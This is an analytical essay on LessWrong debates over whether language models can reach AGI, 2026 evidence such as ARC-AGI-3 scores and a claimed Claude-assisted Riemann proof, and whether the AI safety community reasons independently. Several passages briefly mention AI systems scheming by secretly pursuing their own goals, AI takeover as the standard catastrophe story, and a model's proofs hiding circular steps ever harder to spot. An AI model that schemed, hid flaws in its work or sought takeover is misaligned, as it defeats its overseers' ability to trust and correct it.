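*LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* (2024), a LessWrong post, argues that AGI forecasts depend heavily on whether language models are capable of general reasoning, meaning careful, step-by-step thought that still works in unfamiliar situations. By 2024 models could reason well about most things people asked them, but they had learned from nearly everything people had written, so they might only have been extending examples they had seen. If so, AGI needs at least one more major discovery, and forecasters can't predict when that will happen by extending current trends. The writer also doubted that an AI could carry out a coup if it couldn't schedule a meeting.

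Three kinds of failure seemed most telling. Models were bad at scheduling and at puzzles about rearranging coloured blocks, especially when researchers disguised the block puzzles by renaming their parts. They also did badly on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles by the AI researcher François Chollet, in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples and applies it to a new case. Chollet thought language models could never solve truly new problems, however large they became, and he and Mike Knoop had just offered a $500,000 prize for beating his puzzles.

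This evidence soon weakened. The disguised blocks puzzles used either very odd English, with objects that "feast" one another, or strings of random characters that would baffle most people. A reader pointed out errors in the scheduling study. Within four months, OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, did much better on the blocks puzzles, including the disguised ones. Looking back after 18 months, the writer noted that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had passed 85% on the original ARC puzzles, the score required for the grand prize.

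Some of the early failures, like some of those on Apple's longer puzzles, may also have come from small errors adding up over many steps. In *General Reasoning in LLMs*, the same writer called the question "answered to my satisfaction" and gave language models an 80% chance of reaching AGI if no obstacle, such as a shortage of data or chips, prevented it. AGI here meant the ability to do most intellectual tasks as well as most people.

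That was a reasonable response to losing the evidence. But other doubters had never relied on those puzzles.

### One algorithm for everything

Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, argues that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" and that language models don't have it. His evidence is the human cortex, the outer part of the brain, which he thinks runs a single learning algorithm across about 100 million similar units. Humans invented farming, computers and rockets with essentially the same brain design, which evolved before any of these existed. Someone controlling an unfamiliar robot also improves within hours, without needing a redesigned brain. Byrnes thinks AGI will be able to learn like this, whereas companies today put enormous effort into adapting models to each new kind of work.

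Steven Byrnes thinks language models get almost all their power from imitating human text, which gives them a lot of ability quickly but limits them to roughly what people already know. Children who grow up without a grammatical language invent one, as deaf children in Nicaragua did with a new sign language. But Byrnes says that a model trained on data without grammatical language would never produce any.

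Like the engineer on The Motte, Byrnes points out that a trained model can't go on learning for years. He argues in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026) that a system can't pick up this ability by imitating people who have it. A developer could write a program that keeps collecting data and retraining the model, which might or might not work, but the learning would then come from the program, not from imitation.

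Byrnes's doubts about language models don't make him less worried. He expects that once somebody finds the right algorithm, people could train a system with human-level intelligence on one gaming graphics card. He thinks going from the first impressive results to superintelligence might take 30 person-years of research or less, while *AI 2027* envisages millions. Tens of thousands of groups could then build it, so governments that watched only giant data centres would miss most of those groups.

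One objection is that today's models learn through reinforcement learning as well as imitation, and reinforcement learning can strengthen methods that nobody wrote down. One reader told Byrnes in 2026 that the likely path to AGI was a language model plus a huge variety of such training, so the limits of imitation hardly mattered. Byrnes replied that he already counted this training as part of a language model and still expected it to fall short. He also said he had never published a full case for this view and didn't plan to. The brain shows that a different algorithm can produce general intelligence, but this isn't evidence that language models will fail to do so.

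Byrnes thinks AI can't yet do what an AGI could, such as write a business plan, found a company and build it up to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help. A reader called this an insane standard because hardly any person could meet it. But Byrnes is comparing AI with groups of people, who do build such companies without help from another species. His test comes too late, though, because an AI that passed it would already be changing the economy, and few people would still need to argue about whether such an AI was possible.

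### So much knowledge, so few discoveries

In early 2025 another LessWrong writer, Cole Wyeth, claimed that language models had never done anything important. They had memorised more than any person could, yet he thought they had made "precisely zero" new connections in any science. He argued that a person who knew all of chemistry and medicine would surely notice something specialists had missed. He thought models could solve new problems by standard methods but couldn't do original research.

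In *Have LLMs Generated Novel Insights?*, Abram Demski (2025), an AI safety researcher, asked readers for counterexamples to the claim that LLMs had produced no novel insights. Demski thought a model could plausibly piece together facts that no single text contained. In one experiment, researchers trained a model on the distances between an unnamed city and some known ones. The model then identified the city as Paris and used this to answer other questions. This was a real inference, but it wasn't a new discovery because people already knew where Paris was.

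Readers offered several examples, all with problems. Google's "AI co-scientist" suggested five hypotheses to a team of biologists, one of which matched their unpublished result. But a reader found that the team had already published a related finding and given it to the system. Google DeepMind's FunSearch constructed a mathematical object whose size interested specialists, but it generated millions of programs to do so, and the language model was only one part of the search. In a third case, models proposed a conjecture and found a neater proof than the mathematicians had, but the mathematicians had proved it first.

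Wyeth said in the comments that a proof of any open mathematical conjecture would count, as long as nobody had made up the conjecture for the purpose. His broader standard was "conceptual knowledge production". Months later he was still surprised that nobody had given a better example. He thought even a blind search through ideas should have produced more.

A commenter gave the most useful reply, describing how mathematicians get ideas. They think of five half-baked generalisations, reject four, find that the fifth doesn't work either, and notice an interesting trick along the way. If a model suggests the candidates and a person rejects them, they have produced the insight together. People who give the human all the credit until a model can do the whole job alone will mistake a gradual change for a sudden leap.

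### Ideas that nobody has had yet

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), argued with Demski about how soon AGI would come. Demski had put the chance of AGI by 2030 at about 60%. Benson-Tilsen thought the leading companies' work had less than a 4% chance of producing it by then. He still wanted them to stop immediately, because he considered even a 0.1% chance of killing everyone atrocious.

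In an earlier post, *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, Benson-Tilsen defined AGI as something that affects the world the way humanity does, by figuring out how to figure things out. He thinks this requires several algorithmic ideas that evolution found through an enormous search and that people mostly haven't found yet. He distinguishes forming an idea oneself from copying it. A child largely forms her own concept of a chair and then attaches the word to it, while a language model gets the concept from people's words.

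He also doesn't think the missing ideas are hidden in the training text. Mathematicians publish finished proofs, leave out most of their false starts, and couldn't record every step of their thinking even if they wanted to. A model can therefore learn what people discovered without learning how they discovered it.

Benson-Tilsen also says that when a model does something that seemed to require general intelligence, people conclude only that the model is more intelligent than they thought. They should also conclude that the task requires less intelligence than they thought. This is fair, and chess is a good example of such a task. But someone who always draws only the second conclusion could never learn that a machine was intelligent.

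Demski agreed that models were poor at new and creative tasks. He reported that when he asked them to prove new theorems, their proofs often contained a hidden step that assumed the conclusion, and that newer models still made this error but in ways that were harder to spot. But he pointed out that companies had changed their methods twice in a few years. Models that imitate text are limited by what people write. Training on human feedback raised the limit to what people can recognise as good, and training on checkable problems raised it again. Researchers who fail to fix a weakness can try again, so they don't need a complete theory of intelligence before they start.

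Demski also thought AI could speed up AI research without being very creative, by doing the laborious work so that people have more time to think. Benson-Tilsen agreed this would help, but doubted it would more than double the speed of the search for the missing ideas. He thinks even a very good researcher is lucky to have one such idea in a lifetime, and that the companies aren't looking for ideas of that kind. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has nearly doubled in speed doesn't contradict him, because it measures progress in a research direction he thinks is wrong.

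Benson-Tilsen and Demski didn't settle their disagreement. Benson-Tilsen admitted that he couldn't pass an ideological Turing test for Demski's view, and kept asking Demski what he thought he saw. Demski found this question unhelpful and wanted Benson-Tilsen to name cruxes. Demski also admitted that his median estimate for the arrival of superintelligence was decades away after talking to Benson-Tilsen and less than ten years away after talking to Kokotajlo. This suggests that neither Benson-Tilsen's argument nor Kokotajlo's is strong enough to keep someone convinced who has just heard the other.

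Demski's view is easier to test. He thinks spending on computing can't keep growing at the current rate beyond 2030 unless something extraordinary happens, so a lack of dramatic progress by then should count against today's methods. Suppose Ana thinks it is 50% likely that these methods are enough. If they are, she expects superintelligence by 2030 with a probability of 80%, and if they aren't, with a probability of 5%. If 2030 passes without it, her confidence in the methods should fall to

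(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 17%

A model's success at tasks unlike anything in its training data would count against Benson-Tilsen's view, as would a model that learned as much as a person does from as little data. However, he named no single result that would change his mind.

### New games and open problems

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, is a better test of novelty than the puzzles of 2024. It consists of small interactive games without instructions, so players have to work out the controls and the goal by experimenting. People can solve all of the games, but the best model at the time scored about 0.5%. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra got this score with the foundation's standard harness, the program that connects a model to the games, which is the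 same for every company. With a harness that used OpenAI's own tools for managing what the model keeps in view, it scored 99.9%.

The foundation ran both tests itself, so the scores are well checked. They are strong evidence against the idea that language models can't handle an unfamiliar problem. The difference between the scores suggests that many of the remaining failures on the standard harness came from trouble keeping track of earlier events, which is related to the gap Byrnes describes, and that extra software was enough to fix this. But a short game requires much less memory than years of work.

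Mathematics bears more directly on Wyeth's claim. On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many include proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, which would catch the hidden assumptions that Demski complained about. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors. The company's September claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, came from the same model. According to Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery* (2026), mathematicians say that proof appears correct but nobody has fully vetted it. A single correct proof of a genuine open conjecture would be enough by Wyeth's rule, and with this many candidates, it would be surprising if none qualified.

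The evidence from biology is weaker. In September Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. A group in Copenhagen then said that it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude, as *The New York Times* reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* If scientists give a model most of the clues, its answer is little evidence of whether it could have found them itself. The same doubt arose about the AI co-scientist a year and a half earlier.

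A few famous cases also can't show how often models make discoveries. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) collects public data on the overall rate. By August, people were finding security flaws in software much faster than before and mathematical results somewhat faster, but the rate of finding optimisations (better solutions to problems with a measurable score) had not changed dramatically. Companies may be keeping some discoveries secret, but if being able to check an answer automatically were all that mattered, people should have been finding optimisations faster too.

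### A proof of 250,000 pages

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. He said the work took about six weeks, according to Business Today's *167 year old maths puzzle* (2026). The announcement was a four-page note with an archive of about 175,000 Lean files. He hasn't published a version that people can read, because the machine-generated draft is more than 250,000 pages long.

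A successful Lean check would show that the argument proves the statement at the top of the file. Someone still has to confirm that this statement is the Riemann Hypothesis, because a file that proved something trivial under that name would also pass. Reviewers also have to look for unfinished steps and extra assumptions. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that one independent group had begun running the files on the day of the announcement, but the following week the news site Common Dreams still described the claim as unverified.

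If the proof is correct, it goes far beyond what Wyeth asked for, but it would be less decisive against Benson-Tilsen because a person supplied some of the main ideas. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge started from a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting, which used a calculus technique that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge says that he replaced the technique with a chain of transformations and that Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. He credits Claude with the crucial steps and says that near the end it "far outpaced me". He also admits that he doesn't yet understand all of Claude's contribution, which makes it hard for anyone to say how original it was.

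Brian Conrey, a specialist on the hypothesis, told AFP he didn't think any human had been about to find such a proof, though he hadn't seen a manuscript. Nestor Guillen, a mathematician at New York University, thought the exchange Alpöge described showed AI working "more like a tool". The commenter who answered Wyeth in 2025 would probably agree with both.

Byrnes had used the same problem as an example in 2025, in reply to the objection that if a much better kind of AI were possible, a company would already have found it. He said that a million-dollar prize hadn't produced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis either, and that the proof might still turn out to be simple. The 250,000-page proof isn't simple, although Conrey expects that there are simpler ones. A language model may have helped to find it, which is awkward for Byrnes because he expects language models to help in the search for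 the next kind of AI only as much as programming tools and search engines do.

### What the doubters say now

In June 2026, before the autumn's results, Byrnes said he regretted having written that language models would "plateau". He pointed out that each new version of the chess program Stockfish easily beats the last, but no chess program will take over the world. Language models might likewise keep getting better at some things while staying bad at others that matter more. The revision leaves his test intact, since no AI has built a billion-dollar company by itself. But it makes his view harder to refute, because he can now treat any success in mathematics as another narrow skill, like chess. His prediction that models will always be worse than people at inventing a new kind of AI is the most useful one to track, since it could fail well before an AI runs a large company.

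Other doubters have become either more or less confident. In a comment under Mowshowitz's *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (2025), Thane Ruthenis wrote that he was surer than ever that language models wouldn't scale to AGI, but he still gave about a 20% chance that they would transform the world or kill everyone. Another LessWrong user still believed, as they had long argued, that models couldn't learn enough without changing their parameters, but said that reasoning from this view had made their predictions worse. This user now leaned towards betting that modest changes, such as periodically retraining a model on its own reasoning, would be enough.

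Some doubters won't say what they think language models are missing, because they believe the answer would help someone build AGI. This is sensible if they are right about the danger. But other people can't evaluate an argument they haven't seen, and a thoughtful person's claim to have a good one is only weak evidence for its conclusion.

Even if language models need a further discovery, that discovery may come soon. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander asks how new the next paradigm would have to be. He lists the main steps towards today's models, including modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer (the design that language models use) in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022, and reasoning models in 2024. These came seven, five and two years apart. If the missing piece is about as big as the last one, companies could find it soon, while a replacement for neural networks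 could take decades. A reader of Byrnes's post argued instead that the success of language models is the main reason anyone expects AGI soon. Neuroscientists have studied the brain for a long time without finding its algorithm, so someone who gives up on language models has little reason to expect a replacement within ten years.

Byrnes guesses that AGI is "probably 5–25 years" away. Counting from 2025, that means between 2030 and 2050, with the later date matching the median given by the Forecasting Research Institute's experts.

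## Does the community's make-up distort its judgement of AI?

Byrnes thinks that nearly everyone in AI safety and governance disagrees with him about language models. How strongly this counts against him depends on how those people came to agree. Their agreement would be much weaker evidence if most of them read the same forum, worked for the same few organisations and trusted the same few writers than if they had each studied the question separately.

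### How the field makes its knowledge

Shazeda Ahmed kept meeting people from the AI safety community as a graduate student at Berkeley. She and some colleagues decided to study it in 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried began putting large sums into it. Their paper, *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024), treats AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. The group includes effective altruists and many others as well as rationalists, so what is true of it may not be true of LessWrong.

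Ahmed and her colleagues studied how the community develops and spreads its ideas through web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They imagine a computer science student who joins a university club, reads its recommended books and forums, and takes a job building language models. In her spare time, she reads safety papers posted on the same forums. Eventually she notices that the people who shaped her career are also shaping what companies, journalists and governments think about AI. They describe how these channels reinforce one another but don't measure how much any of them changes people's minds.

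In an interview with Hendrix (2024), *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Ahmed said that some computer science professors had used money from Bankman-Fried's fund to get out of teaching for a semester, and thought of it as an ordinary grant. She had also seen forum users advise one another not to mention a project's connection to effective altruism. She wants researchers to disclose such connections.

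The funding comes from a small group of funders. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) has given over $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the arrival of transformative AI. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses. METR began as a project of Christiano's Alignment Research Center and has hired people from AI companies and Coefficient Giving. Many researchers in the Bay Area also have close friends or partners at the companies whose models they study.

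*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) used co-authorship of papers at 12 conferences to measure how separate AI safety is from AI ethics, a field that concentrates on present harms such as discrimination. It found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. About half would have if the researchers who had worked in only one field had picked partners from among themselves at random. But 51% of researchers with at least two papers had a record that mixed the two fields, so the fields are less separate than the 83.1% figure alone suggests.

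Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used a language model to classify 69,290 conference papers. Only 11% of the safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of the ethics papers. Part of this gap is due to their definitions, since they put each paper in a single category and counted research on discrimination as ethics. They also found that 94% of safety papers relied on automated metrics. This matters more for forecasts of AI's abilities, because researchers who mostly study models through scores that a program can calculate may be slow to notice how well the models work in a hospital or an office.

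### A hundred forecasters who count as three

Suppose a hundred people each estimate when AGI will arrive, and their errors have a standard deviation of ten years. If the errors are independent, the average of the estimates has a standard error of only one year. But suppose the people have read the same essays, so that any two people's errors have a correlation (ρ) of 0.3. Their n = 100 estimates are then worth only as much as

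n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 100 / (1 + 99 × 0.3) ≈ 3.3

independent ones, and the standard error rises to about 5.5 years. Asking more people from the same group hardly helps, since a million of them would also be worth about 3.3.

Nobody has measured this correlation among rationalists, but some of their forecasts clearly depend on one another. Alexander's, for example, depend on the AI Futures Project's. Transformer quotes a paper that raises a similar worry about research on "scheming", in which AI systems secretly pursue goals of their own. The paper compares this research to failed studies of ape language from 50 years ago. It points out that most of the scheming papers were written by a small, overlapping set of people who already argued that AGI might be near.

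Rationalists can fairly reply that people also agree when they have all understood a good argument, as Aumann's perfect reasoners would about everything they had discussed. But this means that agreement alone can't show whether a group is reasoning well or copying. Asking people for their own reasons can help distinguish the two. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) did this in interviews with 17 experts, who were told to answer from their own model of the world and avoid deferring to others. The most common story of catastrophe was the standard one, in which an AI with the wrong goals takes over, but some of the experts rejected its assumptions. They thought their own community's mistakes included insularity and a lack of independent thought. Seventeen people are too few to show how common any of these views is.

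In *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, Frazier (2024) argues that the AI safety community is hard to dismiss as insular, because it includes people from many countries and professions, some of whom would lose money if governments regulated AI. But he defines the community so broadly that most of its members may never have read LessWrong. Their concern about AI is some evidence that the concern is reasonable, but it tells us very little about how independently rationalists think.

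Outside checks could catch errors that the whole group shares. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) reports a pilot study of ten papers on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. Nine of the papers discussed their own limitations, but none cited an independent replication, audit or outside test of its main claim. Because the sample is so small, the true share of papers with an independent check could be as high as 28%.

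Safety researchers often skip formal peer review because it is slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the research group Apollo, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years in other fields. Overworked computer science reviewers also increasingly have ChatGPT write their reviews. A LessWrong post can get better criticism than those reviews within a day, but mostly from people who share the writer's assumptions.

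### How far to trust Yudkowsky

Ben Garfinkel worried in *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates* (2022) that newcomers were adopting Yudkowsky's views without knowing how his earlier forecasts had turned out. He listed several that looked bad. Yudkowsky had predicted that nanotechnology would soon cause human extinction, and had thought his own team might build AGI before 2010. He had also been confident that AI progress would come in a sudden jump at one project and wouldn't need much computing power.

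Garfinkel himself called the examples "cherry-picked". Defenders objected that he had used opinions Yudkowsky held when he was very young and has since disowned, and that the post looked too much like a general assessment of his record. Yudkowsky tells readers on his website to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. Like Marcus's lists of GPT-3's mistakes, the post left out the successes.

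Another defence was that Yudkowsky is overconfident but still useful as a source of ideas, so people should take his claims seriously and lower his probabilities. Suppose he gives 90% to a set of surprising claims, of which 45% come true, while everyone else gives them 5%. His average Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.45 and everyone else's is 0.41, so he does slightly worse than the people who ignored him. But someone who halved his probabilities would score 0.25. It is hard to know how much to lower them, especially for claims about extinction, which nobody can score. Another reader pointed out that an unusually original thinker's probabilities aren't necessarily more reliable than other people's.

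Garfinkel later said he should have either dropped his claim about how much people should defer to Yudkowsky or defended it more explicitly. But he still thought many people were deferring to Yudkowsky. His evidence was "Death with Dignity", Yudkowsky's bleak 2022 post about humanity's chances. Garfinkel thought it contained few substantial arguments, and he couldn't imagine it having nearly as much effect if someone else had written it.

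Yudkowsky has also made mistakes that he counts partly in his favour. He said he lost money betting against the speed of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, because reality was even further from Hanson's view than his own view was. That may be true, but if a theory gets credit when progress is faster than its author expected, it should lose some when progress is slower or depends on more computing power.

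### The charge of ideology

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres think that rationalism belongs to a larger ideology they call TESCREAL, short for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Broadly, followers of the first four hope that technology will transform human beings and spread intelligence through space. Longtermists give great moral weight to how our actions affect the far future. In Silva and Oduro's summary of the argument, the ideology inherited its ideas about intelligence from the early eugenics movement, and its followers expect AI to bring either utopia or extinction. Torres, who spent ten years in the movement, told Hendrix that the leading AI companies grew out of it, and that without it almost nobody would be talking about AGI.

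The journalist Josh Marshall wrote on a similar theme in Talking Points Memo in September 2026, soon after the AI researcher Jacob Coxon, who reportedly spent his formative years among London's rationalists, set off a public alarm about AI. Marshall called the popular versions of effective altruism, rationalism and longtermism "a mix of absurd and nonsensical ideas". It gave him pause that so many people who predict doom believe these ideas, but he added that this doesn't show AI is safe.

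He is right about that, and it is also the best reply a rationalist can give. METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic's models are improving is right or wrong regardless of what its researchers think about colonising space. The charge matters more when people are asked to take someone's word for a forecast. Suppose a transhumanist tells Ana that AGI will arrive within ten years. If he hopes AGI will make him immortal and would say the same whatever the evidence, she learns nothing from his saying it, though she can still examine his argument.

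It is also unclear which way the ideology should bias people. Someone who hopes AI will cure ageing has a motive to believe it will come soon, but no obvious motive to believe it will kill them. There is also evidence that people can come to fear AI without first adopting the rationalists' view of the world. Geoffrey Hinton, who was working on neural networks decades before LessWrong existed, has said that AI replacing humans as the most intelligent beings is a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. Silva and Oduro quote this as an example of how some people's harms get left out.

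Ahmed's main objection, which she made to Hendrix, is that lawmakers who prepare for speculative dangers lose time they could spend on problems with testable solutions. Whether she is right depends on the forecasts of how likely and how close those dangers are.

### Repeating what the companies say

In 2026 a critic writing for effective altruists complained that they were treating AI companies' announcements as facts instead of advertising. The critic's best example was a widely read summary of Claude Mythos Preview, which said that Mythos could turn a bug in the Firefox browser into a working attack 72% of the time, compared with only 1% for Anthropic's previous model. But Anthropic had tested the models on an imitation of Firefox that lacked some of its important defences. Nearly all of Mythos's successes used the same two bugs, which developers had since fixed. When Anthropic removed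 those bugs, Mythos fully succeeded only 4.4% of the time.

This is a serious omission, though 4.4% on the harder test is more than the older model scored on the easier one. A fair comparison would also need the older model's score without the two bugs.

A reader replied that the critic was stricter with optimistic claims about AI's abilities than with sceptical ones. The reader said people had been confidently announcing fundamental limits of language models for years, and that these claims had not held up well. The reader also doubted that companies would describe their products as extremely dangerous, or publish long lists of their own mistakes, just to sell to businesses.

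That point is stronger for the mistakes than for the danger, since a frightening product can also look powerful to investors. Companies also choose what to publish. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set a "much, much lower bar" for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides. If so, an outsider who believes every published result will still overestimate the technology.

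Rationalists don't always take the companies' word. Tadepalli, for example, doubted Anthropic's productivity figures. But he still had to work with numbers that a company had chosen to release.

### What the record is worth

Gwern, Alexander and Cotra were all already taking scaling seriously by 2020, which counts in favour of the community's judgement. But Yudkowsky expected a different kind of AI, and the dates in Bio Anchors and *AI 2027* needed large revisions.

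An admirer can unfairly credit the whole community with Gwern's success while blaming Yudkowsky's failures on him alone, and a critic can do the reverse. In a group this large, somebody will have been right about almost any question. A fairer method would be to take the posts about AI that LessWrong users voted for most in, say, 2015 and 2020, and score every checkable prediction in them. The votes show what members admired at the time, so nobody could select posts afterwards for having been right.

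Even without scores, the record supports the limited conclusion that rationalists were unusually good at noticing that AI would matter, but much worse at predicting how it would work or when it would arrive. That is a reason to read their arguments early and to be cautious about their predicted dates.

### Do good forecasters come to worry, or do worriers take up forecasting?

One LessWrong writer, arguing that superforecasters had a bad record on AI, noted that the top people in a recent AI forecasting contest all seemed to be on the worried side. The writer admitted to going only by the names they recognised, which is a biased sample. If the observation is correct, it might mean that good forecasters become worried when they look at AI, or that worried people are more likely to enter contests about it.

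Suppose 700 of the 1,000 entrants in a forecasting contest are worried about AI. If worried and unworried people forecast equally well, about 14 of the top 20 will be worried, because more of them entered. If only 400 entrants were worried and they still took 14 of the top 20 places, they would have done much better than the rest, with 3.5% of them reaching the top 20 compared with 1%. To tell these cases apart, you need a list of everyone who entered as well as the list of winners.

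Even a higher success rate might not mean greater skill. People who worry about AI mostly expect fast progress, so they will tend to do well as a group when progress is fast and badly when it is slow. So one contest is closer to a single test of that shared expectation than to hundreds of tests of individual judgement.

Selection also affects which arguments people come across. Suppose a hundred people read the case for AI catastrophe, and ten find it convincing. Those ten each spend 1,000 hours developing it, while the other ninety each spend an hour on their objections. A newcomer will find more than a hundred times as much work on one side, even though most readers rejected the argument. So a shortage of detailed rebuttals is only weak evidence that the argument has no good rebuttal.

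People who stay may also learn to sound alike. *The Seeker's Game*, a collection of vignettes from the Bay Area, describes a man called Adrian who develops ideas by free association and feels he has to disguise this to fit LessWrong's norms. One vignette can't show how common this is, and people who argue in the same style can still reach different conclusions. But if people like Adrian leave, the community misses whatever they would have noticed.

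Better data could separate these explanations. Before entrants make any forecasts, contest organisers could ask all of them how worried they are about AI, then publish everyone's scores. Researchers could also follow a group of forecasters for several years. If skill leads to worry, those with the best records on elections and wars should become more worried than the others as they learn about AI. If worry leads people to take up forecasting, they should already be worried before their first forecast.

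The most convincing test would be to recruit people with no strong view about AI and pay a randomly chosen half to study it for a hundred hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's sceptics spent nearly that long on its joint project without becoming much more worried, which counts against the idea that anyone who looks closely at AI becomes worried. But the institute had chosen them because they were sceptical. Recruiting undecided people would avoid this problem, as long as the researchers also questioned those who got bored and dropped out.
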